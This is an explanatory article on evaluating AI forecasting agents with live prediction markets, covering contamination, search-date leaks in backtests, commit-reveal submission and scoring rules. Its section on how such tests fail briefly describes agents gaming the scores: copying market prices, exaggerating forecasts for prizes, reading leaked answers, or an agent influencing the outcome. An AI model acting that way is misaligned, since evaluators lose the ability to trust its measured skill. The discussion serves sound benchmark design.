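# Live prediction markets as contamination-resistant evaluations of AI agents

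## What does it mean to test an AI agent on a live prediction market?

A live prediction-market evaluation tests an AI system by having it forecast future events that people are currently betting on. The testers record each forecast and score it once the outcome is known. The system is usually an agent, meaning an AI model that has tools, such as web search or an interface for placing orders, and decides its own steps. The questions come from prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not.

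Researchers began to use open questions of this kind because ordinary benchmarks become less reliable over time. A benchmark such as MMLU, a widely used exam of general knowledge, is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Developers train models on text from across the web, and sooner or later that text includes the questions, the answers, or both. Researchers call this contamination. *FutureX* (2025), the paper behind one of the live tests below, points out that a high score may then reflect memory instead of reasoning.

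Forecasting tests on past events have the same weakness. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, give the example "Will a nuclear weapon be detonated in 2023", which is a fair question only for a model whose training data stop before the end of that year. They see three problems with such questions. Each new generation of models has later training data, so the questions go stale. A model's knowledge cutoff is only an estimate, and later stages of training can add newer facts. Developers also gain financially from a good score, and it is hard for outsiders to detect when a developer has tuned a model to a known test.

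A live evaluation records the forecast before the outcome exists, so the outcome cannot be in the training data. The main alternative is a backtest, which poses questions about past events and blocks the agent's access to anything published after a chosen date. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) uses a backtest because live testing is slow. Scores often arrive weeks or months after the forecasts, and agents tested in different periods answer different questions.

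### One contract, from listing to payout

Wang and colleagues use the example of whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed 0.6%, the figure first published for the first quarter. Suppose an exchange lists a contract on this question in early July. (The prices below are invented.) The listing includes a resolution rule, which names the source of the answer, here the Office for National Statistics release of 13 August. In the rule, "first estimate" means that a later revision does not affect the outcome, and "exceed" means that a figure of exactly 0.6% counts as No.

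Traders can buy Yes or No contracts on an event. A Yes contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and a No contract does the reverse (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-as-a-Prophet*). Together the two always pay $1, so if Yes trades at 60 cents, No should trade near 40. Fees can push the sum of the two prices slightly away from $1, and Yang and colleagues rescale the prices to correct for that.

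The price can be read as a rough probability because traders buy or sell when they expect to profit. Someone who thinks Yes has a 70% chance expects the contract to pay 70 cents on average, and so expects to profit by buying it at 60 cents. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% expects to profit at that price by selling Yes or buying No. Purchases push the price up and sales push it down until the two sides balance. A price of 60 cents only approximates the probability traders assign to Yes, since fees, limited budgets and attitudes to risk also affect the price.

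A contract has no single price at any moment. Traders post offers to buy (bids) and offers to sell (asks), each with a price and a quantity, and the exchange lists them in an order book. If the highest bid is $0.58 and the lowest ask is $0.62, the spread is the four-cent gap between them. Researchers usually use "market price" to mean the midpoint, $0.60, but an agent that wants to buy contracts immediately has to pay the ask, $0.62.

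Now suppose that sellers offer only 500 contracts at 0.62 and another 1,000 at 0.66. An agent that buys 1,000 contracts pays 500 × $0.62 + 500 × $0.66 = $640, or 64 cents each. This uses up the offers at 0.62, so the lowest ask is now 0.66 and the midpoint is 0.62. The probability implied by the midpoint has risen by two points without any new information about the British economy. Liquidity is the amount that traders can buy or sell without moving the price much, and a thin market has little of it. An agent can avoid paying the ask by posting its own bid and waiting, at the risk that nobody accepts it. The trader who posts an order is the maker, the trader who accepts it is the taker, and their fees can differ.

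Over the following weeks the price moves as news arrives, and holders can close their positions early. On Kalshi, the holder of a Yes contract does this by buying a No contract, and the exchange cancels the pair (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Prediction Arena*). A trader can therefore make or lose money on a question long before anyone knows the answer.

On 13 August the statistics office publishes its figure. If it is 0.7%, the exchange resolves the question to Yes and the agent receives $1,000, less fees, for the contracts it bought for $640. If it is 0.6%, the contracts are worthless. Even carefully written questions sometimes end in a dispute or an annulment.

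### The Brier score

An agent can also forecast a market question without buying anything, by stating a probability. The usual way to grade that probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability the agent gave on question i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 0.5 every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

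*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) gives an example that fits the growth contract. The market price is 0.60, the agent forecasts 0.80, and the event happens. The agent scores (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04. The price, treated as a forecast, scores (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. The difference, 0.12, is the agent's edge over the market on this question.

If the event had not happened, the agent would have scored 0.64 against the market's 0.36, an edge of −0.28. So the agent can lose more than it can gain by departing from the market price. On average, it matches the market's score if the true chance of the event is 70%, halfway between the two forecasts, and beats it if the chance is higher. Testers average over many questions because they can't tell from one result whether the true chance was above or below 70%. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected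 score by reporting the probability it believes.

Some leaderboards rescale the Brier score so that higher is better. Wang and colleagues report a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), which gives 50 to a constant forecast of 0.5 and 100 to a perfect forecaster. ForecastBench now uses a version that adjusts for question difficulty, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

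### What the existing tests record

Some live tests collect probabilities, others collect plain answers, and others let the agent trade.

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, collects probability forecasts. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, it releases 500 questions every two weeks and gives entrants 24 hours to answer. Half are "market" questions, which come from Polymarket and similar sites but also from sites such as Metaculus, where people submit probability estimates instead of trading. The other half are "dataset" questions, which software generates by filling in templates from public databases. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. A baseline leaderboard shows how models do without extra tools, and a tournament leaderboard accepts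 any tools or combination of models.

ForecastBench also compares AI forecasts with those of members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, notes in *The Copier Line* that the superforecasters gave their answers in July 2024. Dominus also explains that tournament entrants can see each market question's price from ten days before the forecasts are due, which matters when interpreting the scores.

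Prophet Arena, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, takes all its questions from prediction markets and controls what the models read. A single search agent gathers the news, and every model receives the same articles along with the latest prices and trading volumes, so differences in score reflect how well the models reason, not how well they search. The benchmark measures Brier scores, the return that bets based on the forecasts would have earned, and calibration (whether events given a 70% chance, for example, happen about 70% of the time). It uses the market price as a baseline forecaster.

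Because of this control, Prophet Arena tests the models inside agents more than the agents themselves. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) treat agency as a matter of degree in their survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*. A model that answers one prompt is at the low end, and a system that searches the open web, reads, and revises its forecast over many steps is near the high end. Scores for one kind of system may not apply to the other.

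Foresight Arena (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov) takes yes-or-no questions from Polymarket and is open to anyone's agent. Before the deadline, each agent submits a cryptographic fingerprint of its forecasts, and afterwards it reveals the forecasts. A program on a public blockchain checks that the two match, so no entrant can copy a rival's forecast or change its own after the fact. The agents do not trade. Foresight Arena compares each forecast with the midpoint price at the deadline.

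*FutureX* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test specifically for agents, also called FutureX, that draws on a wider range of sources. Its builders started from 2,008 websites and kept 195, including news sites, stock exchanges, government statistics pages and entertainment charts. These supply about 500 questions a week, many of them open-ended, such as the highest price a given share will reach on a given day. The builders cut back on yes-or-no market questions, from 193 to 36 in one week, because random guessing gets half of them right. Each system has up to 30 minutes per question, and software collects the correct answers from the web after the resolution date. FutureX grades answers rather than probabilities and sorts questions into four levels of difficulty. By March 2026, the levels counted for 10, 20, 30 and 40% of the overall score, according to *Harnessing Pre-Resolution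 Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026). Most of the questions have no market price to compare with the agent's answer.

Metaculus centres its comparison on human forecasters. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a programme with a leaderboard of AI models that all receive the same prompt, tournaments in which developers enter their own bots for prize money, and human baselines. The rules of Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* forbid human help while a bot is forecasting and require the bot to post its reasoning with each forecast. That season had 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots to prevent copying. Metaculus' main measure, the peer score, compares each forecast with other entrants' forecasts on the same question.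 Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) describes a similar contest in the latest season between ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots.

In Prediction Arena, agents make trades instead of stating probabilities. From 12 January to 9 March 2026, Zhang and colleagues let six AI models trade real money, with $10,000 in each account. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each agent saw current prices and its holdings, could search the web and keep notes, and decided whether to buy or sell. On Kalshi, all agents chose from the same 29 series of markets, while on Polymarket they could search the whole exchange. No agent could put more than 15% of its account into one market.

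The ranking uses account value, which is cash plus what the agent's contracts would sell for at the current bid. In the growth example, an agent starts with $10,000 and spends $640 on 1,000 contracts. At the bid of 0.58, those contracts are worth $580, so the account drops to $9,940 before any news arrives. The $60 loss comes from the spread and the shortage of cheap offers, and does not reflect the quality of the forecast.

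Zhang and colleagues also ran four newer models in paper trading, where an agent sees live prices but its orders are only simulated. Paper trading is cheap and doesn't affect the real price, but the tester has to assume that real traders would have accepted each order. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) also simulates trades, but it is a backtest because it uses past order books from Kalshi. Its simulation includes fees and the difference between makers and takers.

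| Test | Source of questions | Tools | What it scores | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Half markets and forecasting sites, half databases | None (baseline) or any (tournament) | Probabilities | Market price, superforecasters, public |
| Prophet Arena | Prediction markets | None; testers supply news and prices | Probabilities and hypothetical returns | Market price |
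| Foresight Arena | Polymarket | Entrant's choice | Sealed probabilities | Midpoint price |
| FutureX | 195 websites | From none to full web research | Correct answers, weighted by difficulty | Other AI systems |
| FutureEval tournaments | Metaculus | Entrant's choice, no human help | Forecasts, by peer score | Other bots, professional forecasters |
| Prediction Arena, paper trading | Kalshi, Polymarket | Search, notes, simulated orders | Simulated account value | Starting sum, other models |
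| Prediction Arena, real money | Kalshi, Polymarket | Search, notes, real orders | Account value | Starting sum, other models |

### How such a test could fail

A question can stay open after its answer has leaked, so an agent with web search may find the answer. An agent can also look up a price of 0.60, submit 0.60, and earn the market's score without doing any forecasting. If only first place wins a prize, an entrant may do better with exaggerated forecasts than with honest ones. Thin trading makes prices and profits unreliable. It also makes it cheaper to move a price on purpose, which shifts the baseline that agents have to beat.

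Finally, an agent or its owner might change the outcome. This is unlikely for the UK growth figure, but some markets concern much smaller events that one person could control. For example, one question that the FutureX filters removed was whether the person who wrote it would finish reading a particular book by the end of July.

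## Does asking about the future remove contamination?

Asking about the future removes most contamination, but only for forecasts made before the answer becomes public. An answer can reach a model through its training data, a web search, or sometimes the question itself. Tests on past events show how each leak works.

### How backtests give away their answers

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the main kinds of leak in backtests, including leaks from the model's memory. Testers usually ask a model only about events after its stated knowledge cutoff and assume that its training data does not include the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues asked the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. In line with its stated cutoff of October 2023, the model answered that there was no public record of a meeting.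 When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since the press was already discussing a November visit in October. Still, using only events after a model's release date is safer than relying on its stated cutoff, because most developers leave a model's weights unchanged after release.

Agents that search the web can also find the answers during a backtest. Testers often limit the search to pages dated before a chosen day, but the dates on web pages are unreliable. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January to September of that year. One result dated 14 January highlighted the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

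Even a genuinely old page can leak information about later events through its search ranking, because search engines rank old pages with today's methods. A search for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, put articles about US politics near the top. That date had no special link to politics until the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Nobody can rerun the 2019 search engine to check how it would have ranked the same pages, so the leak is strongly suspected but not proven.

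A question can also contain a clue to its answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a tester reuses the question in 2025. A model that knows the year and knows the question has been resolved can infer that the answer is No, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in a way that made forecasting unnecessary.

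Questions written from old news reports have a similar flaw. One asks whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask this unless it had happened. In the dataset that contains this question, even simple classifiers answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly.

### How often date filters fail

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured leaks from search using 393 Metaculus questions that resolved between 2021 and 2025. An AI model wrote 10 to 20 search queries for each question. The researchers ran the queries on Google and DuckDuckGo, with filters that should have excluded everything published after the question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. Another AI model, which knew the outcome, then graded each page from 0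 (no relevant later information) to 4 (reveals the answer). People also graded 134 of the pages. The model's grades matched theirs 76% of the time, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

About a third of the pages contained information from after the cutoff. On Google, 71% of questions had at least one page with a strong clue (a grade of 3 or 4), and 41% had a page that revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo the figures were 81% and 55%.

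Some of these pages had changed after they were published. One question from 2021 asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, and the filter let through a missile database that dated from 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. For the same question, Google returned a 2016 article with nothing recent in its text, but a list of related articles on the page gave away the answer by mentioning a launch in December 2023. Other pages gave a false date for their last update. A page can also leak an answer by omission. If a timeline of relations between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 and mentions no war, a model can infer that there was no war by 2024.

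El Lahib and colleagues also tested how much the leaks help a forecaster, using 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page revealing the answer. The model gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.244 without any pages and 0.242 with only clean pages, both close to the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast. With only the pages graded 3 or 4, about five per question, it scored 0.108. This test probably overstates the effect on an ordinary backtest, because every question had a leaked answer and the model did not have to pick out the leaked pages from the 70 or so clean ones that came with them.

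Leaks were less common for recent questions. With a 2021 cutoff, about 46% of the pages Google returned contained later information, compared with 27% with a 2025 cutoff, presumably because older pages had had more time to change. But Tao, Li and Fan (2026) found in *ForecastGym* that even a backtest covering only the last few weeks is not safe. Starting on 14 September 2026, they collected search results for 150 open questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, all due to close within two weeks. They then repeated the searches for 60 questions that had been settled, filtering out later pages.

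Filtered results from the search service Serper all but stated the outcome for 43% of the questions, compared with 60% for Tavily and 92% for Exa. Exa's filter removed pages with late dates but let through undated pages, which made up 61% of its results. Many of the leaks were final scores, earnings announcements and lists of software changes, so the leak rate may be lower for topics with less frequent news. The leaks had a large effect on Brier scores, where lower is better. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.224 with the results Tavily returned before the outcome, 0.137 with Tavily's filtered results from afterwards, and 0.080 with Exa's filtered results.

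### What a live test prevents

The outcome of an open market does not exist yet, so testers do not have to trust a developer's stated training cutoff, and it does not matter if the developer updated the model the day before the test. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov claim that open markets have "inherent immunity" to contaminated training data, which is true for memorised outcomes.

Asking about events that haven't happened yet also eliminates search leaks. A page that an agent reads in July may show the wrong date or have been edited recently, but nobody can have added a fact from August. The search engine also can't rank the page by what people will care about in August. Question writers don't know the outcome either, so they can't use hindsight to choose or word a question.

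Scoring only the questions that have resolved so far can still leak information about the answers. Suppose an agent forecasts in 2026 whether a country will have a civil war before 2036, and the testers publish scores in 2027. If the question has resolved by then, it must have resolved to Yes. The agent can therefore improve its 2027 score by giving a high probability, even if it thinks a war is unlikely. Foresight Arena leaves out markets that have not resolved at the time of scoring, so it has this problem if it includes questions with distant deadlines. For backtests, Paleka and colleagues suggest using only questions for which every possible answer can be checked by the scoring date, which also works here.

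A live test also does nothing to stop an agent from copying other people's forecasts.

### When the answer comes out early

Exchanges often resolve a question some time after the answer is public. In the UK growth example, the second quarter is already over when the contract is listed in early July. Nobody outside the statistics office can look up the growth figure yet, so forecasting it still takes skill. After the office publishes the figure on 13 August, a forecaster can look it up online, but the question still counts as "live" until the exchange resolves it.

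The gap can last for months. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) considered a question about which country the Pan American Health Organization would review alongside the United States on 13 April 2026, at a meeting on countries at risk of losing their measles-free status. The organisation had already named Mexico in a notice on 16 January. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model with web search, judged that the answer had been clear since 11 November 2025, when Canada had just lost its status and the United States and Mexico were the only other countries close to the limit. Goel and colleagues dropped the question, but a live test that opened in February could easily have included it as a question about April.

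Tao and colleagues' work suggests how common this is in live tests. They stopped collecting search results when the event began, the question was settled or its deadline passed, whichever came first. Even so, the last results collected all but stated the outcome for 10% of the 60 questions. Some of these were false alarms by the AI model that checked the pages, but in most the result was already public. One question in the full set asked whether a Metascore, an average of critics' reviews, would be above 90. Scores above that level appeared online the day after release. The models they tested raised their forecasts sharply, while the market price stayed below 50%, and the answer was Yes. The models beat the traders by finding a published number, which is a useful skill for an agent but little evidence of how well it can predict something that nobody has published.

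Prophet Arena excludes forecasts made within three hours of resolution. Yang and colleagues found that market prices became much more accurate as resolution approached, and eventually more accurate than the models they tested. Some markets stay open during the event, so traders can react to each goal in a match, while the models have only the articles the testers collected earlier. Yang and colleagues concluded that forecasts in the last few hours mainly measure access to news.

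Three hours is a reasonable limit for sport, which made up 76% of Yang and colleagues' events, but they measure it back from resolution, not from when the answer becomes known. If an exchange takes a day to resolve a question after the answer is known, a model could read the answer 20 hours before resolution and its forecast would still count. The problem is worse for events with several contracts, because they count the three hours back from when the last contract resolves. One Prophet Arena event asks which people President Trump will officially meet in 2025, with a separate contract for each person. A contract on someone he met in February could therefore pass the filter in November unless they remove it separately.

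Tao and colleagues' rule of stopping when the event starts is safer for matches and elections than for album sales or review scores, which become known gradually. When choosing questions, they also exclude markets priced below 10% or above 90%, which removes many that are already decided. This filter can miss some decided questions because traders can be slow to notice a published answer, as the Metascore question shows.

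### Proving that a forecast came first

A live result is only convincing if nobody could have changed the forecast after the event. The simplest protection is a timestamp. The organiser receives each forecast, records the time and keeps a copy. Outsiders then have to trust the organiser's records. Publishing every forecast immediately would solve this, but it would let entrants copy one another. Foresight Arena avoids both problems with a procedure called commit-reveal, which works as follows:

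1. The organisers open a round of about seven Polymarket questions, the same for every agent, and set a deadline.
2. An agent chooses its probabilities and writes each as a whole number from 0 to 10,000, so that 0.80 becomes 8,000. It adds the number of the round and a "salt", a long random number that it keeps secret.
3. The agent puts all of this through a hash function, a calculation that turns any data into a short fingerprint. The same data always give the same fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the fingerprint to the data. The agent submits the fingerprint before the deadline, and a public blockchain records it.
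4. At the deadline, the organisers store the midpoint price of each market for later comparison.
5. The agent then reveals its probabilities and its salt. A program on the blockchain recalculates the fingerprint and accepts the forecast only if the two match.
6. After the time for revealing forecasts has passed, the program reads the outcomes from the record that Polymarket itself uses and calculates the scores.

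The salt stops rivals from working out a forecast from its fingerprint. A single question has only 10,001 possible forecasts, so without a salt a rival could calculate the fingerprint of each one and see which matched.

This procedure proves that the forecast existed before the deadline and has not changed since, but not that the answer was still unknown at the deadline or that an AI model made the forecast without a person's help. It also cannot force anyone to reveal a forecast, so an entrant who learns the outcome before the reveal period ends might keep a bad forecast hidden, unless the rules penalise that. Since anyone can register, a developer could enter several agents and advertise only the best one. So far there is little evidence on how these weaknesses affect live rounds, because the scores that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov report come from a simulation.

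### What live tests cost

The most obvious drawback is the wait for scores. By the time developers learn whether a change improved their agent, the model inside it may be out of date. Tao and colleagues opened their questions on 14 September 2026, and OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 29 September.

Nobody can repeat a live test under the same conditions, because the news and prices change. If an agent does badly, its developers cannot test how it would have done with a different search tool. When each agent does its own searching, it is hard to tell whether a good score came from finding better information or from reasoning better about it. Tao and colleagues found that switching search services changed the Brier score of Gemini 3.8 Flash by up to 0.043, while the gap between the best and worst of the four models they compared was only 0.027.

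Models tested at different times also face different questions, some much harder than others. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who knows the true probability *b* of every event has an expected Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*). That is 0.25 for events with a 50% chance and 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. A model tested in a month full of unlikely events could therefore get a far better (lower) score than an equally good model tested in a month of close elections. Difficulty also depends on how far ahead the forecasts are made, since the same event may be very uncertain a week before and nearly certain on the day. Testers can reduce the problem by comparing each model with the market price on the same questions, or by adjusting for difficulty as ForecastBench does. The cleanest comparison is still to have all the models answer the same questions at the same time, so a new model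 has to wait for a new round.

### Replaying the past with frozen pages

Several groups have tried to avoid these drawbacks by saving web pages or posts and letting agents search only the saved copies. Agents can then "forecast" events that are already over, and testers can score the forecasts immediately and repeat the test.

Goel and colleagues built FutureSim around a fixed collection of news articles after an attempt with ordinary search leaked future results. In a simulation set on 30 January 2026, an agent searched for the favourites in the women's downhill at the Winter Olympics. The Brave search service returned a page dated 9 January that listed the medal winners of the 8 February race. FutureSim adds each day's articles as the simulated date advances, and agents have no other access to the internet. To prevent leaks through ranking, the search tool uses a language model whose training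 ended in mid-2025, before any of the events.

*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replays Polymarket questions with an archive of Reddit posts. A database rule restricts every search to posts created before the chosen date, so an agent cannot get round the limit by changing its query. BTF-2, from the forecasting company FutureSearch, uses web pages that the company saved in advance. ForecastGym uses the search results that Tao and colleagues recorded while their questions were open.

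| Benchmark | Questions | Source of the questions | What agents can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindcast | 216 | Polymarket, before the outcome | 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments |
| FutureSim | 330 | AI-written from news reports, after the outcome | 7.4 million news articles |
| BTF-2 | 1,417 | FutureSearch, before the outcome | Saved web pages |
| ForecastGym | 150 | Polymarket and Kalshi, before the outcome | 131,000 saved search results |

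Replays let researchers change one thing at a time. Goel and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 through the first three months of 2026 twice, once with fresh news every day and once with only the articles available at the start. Its final accuracy was 24.8% with the fresh news and 17.9% without it. In a live test, they would have had to decide on this comparison before the start and run both versions at the same time.

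Frozen pages do not stop a model from remembering the outcome. FutureSearch says that saving the pages in advance guarantees "no leakage of the future", but that can only be true of the pages. The questions in BTF-2 are about October to December 2025, so a model trained on text from 2026 may know the answers. FutureSearch has also published the dataset online, with each question's outcome and an explanation of it. Future models may well train on it, which is how ordinary benchmarks become contaminated. Goel and colleagues relied on the models' stated knowledge cutoffs, although Goel was among the researchers who had warned that these dates are unreliable.

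The choice of questions can also leak information about the answers. FutureSim's questions come from Al Jazeera articles about events that had already happened. One question is who will be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister, which suggests that somebody will be. Goel and colleagues report that one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, lost points because it often gave answers such as "no new appointment". Such answers are often sensible forecasts in real life, but they are nearly always wrong when the questions are written from news reports. A model that guesses this has an advantage it would not have in a live test.

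Hindcast's questions come from a real market, but Ye and colleagues kept only those for which they found strong evidence in earlier Reddit posts. They judged the evidence using an AI model that knew the outcome and looked for posts supporting it. This selection probably favours events that Reddit users predicted correctly, so an agent that believes what it reads there may do better than it would on new questions. They also balanced the set so that about half the answers are Yes, although 83% of the resolved markets they started with ended in No. BTF-2 avoids both problems because its questions were written before the outcomes and were not rebalanced, and 27% of them resolved to Yes.

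Leaks through ranking depend on the search tool. According to El Lahib and colleagues, the first version of FutureSearch's benchmark showed agents only saved pages but ranked them with live Google search, so the ranking could reflect later events. FABench, the backtest by Wang and colleagues, combines saved pages with live web search and screens the live results for leaks. Paleka and colleagues point out that screening can make an agent look better than it was. Before an article was updated with the outcome, it may have contained a wrong prediction that would have misled the agent, and removing the article removes that prediction too.

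Replays also go stale. Ye and colleagues say that Hindcast can keep up with new models by adding markets that resolve later. But its archive ends in January 2026, so the later a market closes, the older the agent's information will be. Half of the current questions closed at least 23 days after the last post an agent could read. Replays also cannot show whether an agent's forecasts or actions would have changed events, because the recorded events stay the same whatever the agent does. This limit matters particularly when evaluating agents.

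ForecastGym comes closest to combining the two approaches. Its evidence was collected live, so page edits and later search rankings cannot affect it, and any model can read the same results afterwards. The collection cost only about $130. But agents have to work with searches that another AI model planned in advance, so the test shows little about how well they search for themselves. Tao and colleagues also rank a model only on questions that opened after its release, so they left GPT-6.1 Sol out of the ranking, although they ran it on the September questions and saw no sign that it knew the answers. To rank it, they would need to collect new questions and wait for the outcomes.

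## Which scores make honest forecasting the best strategy?

Under the Brier score, honest forecasting is the best strategy for a forecaster who wants the best average score, but exaggerating can work better for one who wants to finish first. An AI agent's honest forecast is the best probability it can produce. Developers can adjust that number before the agent submits it, and they have a reason to if a different number improves their chance of a prize.

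### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Suppose an agent thinks an event has probability q but reports p. If the event happens, the Brier loss is (1 − p)², and if it does not, the loss is p². The expected loss is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The agent cannot change q(1 − q), which depends only on the event. The other term, (p − q)², is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the agent does best by reporting q. Small departures from q increase the expected loss only slightly. If q is 0.7, an honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.21, and a forecast of 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.22.

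Nechepurenko and Shuvalov prove that scoring an agent by its edge over the market also makes honest forecasting the best strategy. The market's score does not depend on the agent's forecast, so the agent maximises its expected edge by minimising its own expected loss. Both results assume that the agent cannot influence the event or the price.

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not, where ln is the natural logarithm. The best possible score is 0, and worse scores are more negative. The expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above it, so the honest report is again the best one. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of rolling a six with a fair die, where a forecast of 17% scores −0.45 on average, compared with −0.54 for 5%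 and −0.51 for 30%.

The logarithmic score penalizes mistaken near-certainty much more than the Brier score does. An agent that raises its forecast from 99% to 99.9% gains only 0.009 on the logarithmic score if the event happens, and loses an extra 2.3 if it does not. The extra loss on the Brier score is 0.018. A forecast of 0% for something that happens has a logarithmic score of minus infinity, so Metaculus limits yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

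This difference can change which agent wins. Suppose an event has a 2% chance, and one agent forecasts 0.1% while another forecasts 5%. The first agent has the better expected Brier score, and the second has the better expected logarithmic score. Both scores reward honesty, but organisers have to decide which errors matter more. If people will use the forecasts to prepare for rare disasters, the logarithmic score is probably the better choice.

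### Why accuracy and calibration are not enough

Tests that count only correct answers can miss overconfidence. Yang and colleagues give the example of an event with a 60% chance, which Alice forecasts at 0.6 and Bob at 1.0. If they have to answer yes or no, both say yes and are right 60% of the time. Their expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.24 for Alice and 0.40 for Bob, because Bob is far too confident. FutureX grades answers, so it cannot separate two such agents on a yes-or-no question.

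Setting each forecaster's score equal to the probability they assigned to the correct outcome is worse, because it rewards exaggeration. In the die example, the honest forecast of 17% earns 0.72 on average under this rule, a forecast of 5% earns 0.80, and a forecast of 0% earns even more.

Calibration is also inadequate as the only score. In BTF-2, 27% of the questions resolved to Yes, so an agent that answered 27% to every question would have been perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about any of them. Its Brier score would have been 0.197, so reporting both scores would expose this strategy.

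### Hanson's market scoring rule

The economist Robin Hanson turned proper scoring rules into a type of market. The market always displays one probability, and anyone can change it. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of the probability they set, minus the score of the one they replaced. A trader therefore earns money only by improving the forecast.

With the logarithmic score, a trader who moves the price of Yes from p₀ to p₁ receives b × ln(p₁/p₀) if the event happens and b × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if it does not. The liquidity parameter, b, sets how much money it takes to move the price. Suppose b is 100 and a trader moves the price from 0.5 to 0.8. The trader gains 100 × ln(0.8/0.5) = $47.00 if the event happens and loses $91.63 if it does not, since 100 × ln(0.2/0.5) = −91.63. The trade is the same as buying about 139 Yes contracts at an average price of 66 cents.

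A trader who thinks the true chance is 0.8 does best by moving the price to exactly 0.8:

| New price | Profit if Yes | Profit if No | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $33.6 | −$51.1 | $16.7 |
| 0.8 | $47.0 | −$91.6 | $19.3 |
| 0.9 | $58.8 | −$160.9 | $14.8 |

Each trader in effect pays for the forecast they replace, so most payments cancel out. The sponsor covers only the difference in score between the first price and the last. If the liquidity parameter b is 100 and the starting price is 0.5, the sponsor can lose at most 100 × ln 2, or $69.3, however many people trade.

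Nechepurenko and Shuvalov write that this rule "provides the theoretical foundation for modern platforms such as Polymarket". That is misleading, because Polymarket and Kalshi both use order books. Foresight Arena's own baseline is the midpoint between the bid and ask prices, which Hanson's market would not need because it has no gap between them.

Hanson's guarantee that honest forecasting is the best strategy does not carry over to an order book. A trader who thinks Yes has a 70% chance would expect no profit from buying at 70 cents, so the trader might bid 62 cents and wait. How far the price moves then depends on the trader's budget and on what others are offering. Trading profit depends on the size and timing of bets as well as on forecasting skill.

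### Waiting and bluffing

Even in Hanson's market, honesty is the best strategy only for traders who ignore the effect of today's trade on tomorrow's profits. Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, gives the example of an expert who forecasts a number over several days. Suppose the number is a company's earnings, which turn out to be 100, and each hint is either 110 or 90, with equal chance. Nobody knows the size of the error, so one hint does not reveal the answer, but anyone who sees both values can average them to get 100.

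The expert receives a private hint on Sunday, the public receives one on Monday, and the expert receives another on Tuesday, the day before the company announces its earnings. If the expert reveals Sunday's hint, there is a 50% chance that Monday's hint differs from it and the whole market works out the answer. If the expert stays quiet, there is a 75% chance that the three hints include both values, and only the expert will have seen them all. In that case, the expert can announce the exact answer on Tuesday and collect the reward.

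A trader can also gain by lying. Suppose that a trader in the market above believes the chance is 0.8 but first moves the price from 0.5 down to 0.3. If nobody else trades before the trader moves it up to 0.8, the two trades have the same combined expected profit as one honest trade, $19.3. If the false signal leads others to push the price down to 0.2 first, the expected profit rises to $49.0. But if others return the price to 0.5 before the second trade, the trader can expect to lose $14.9 overall.

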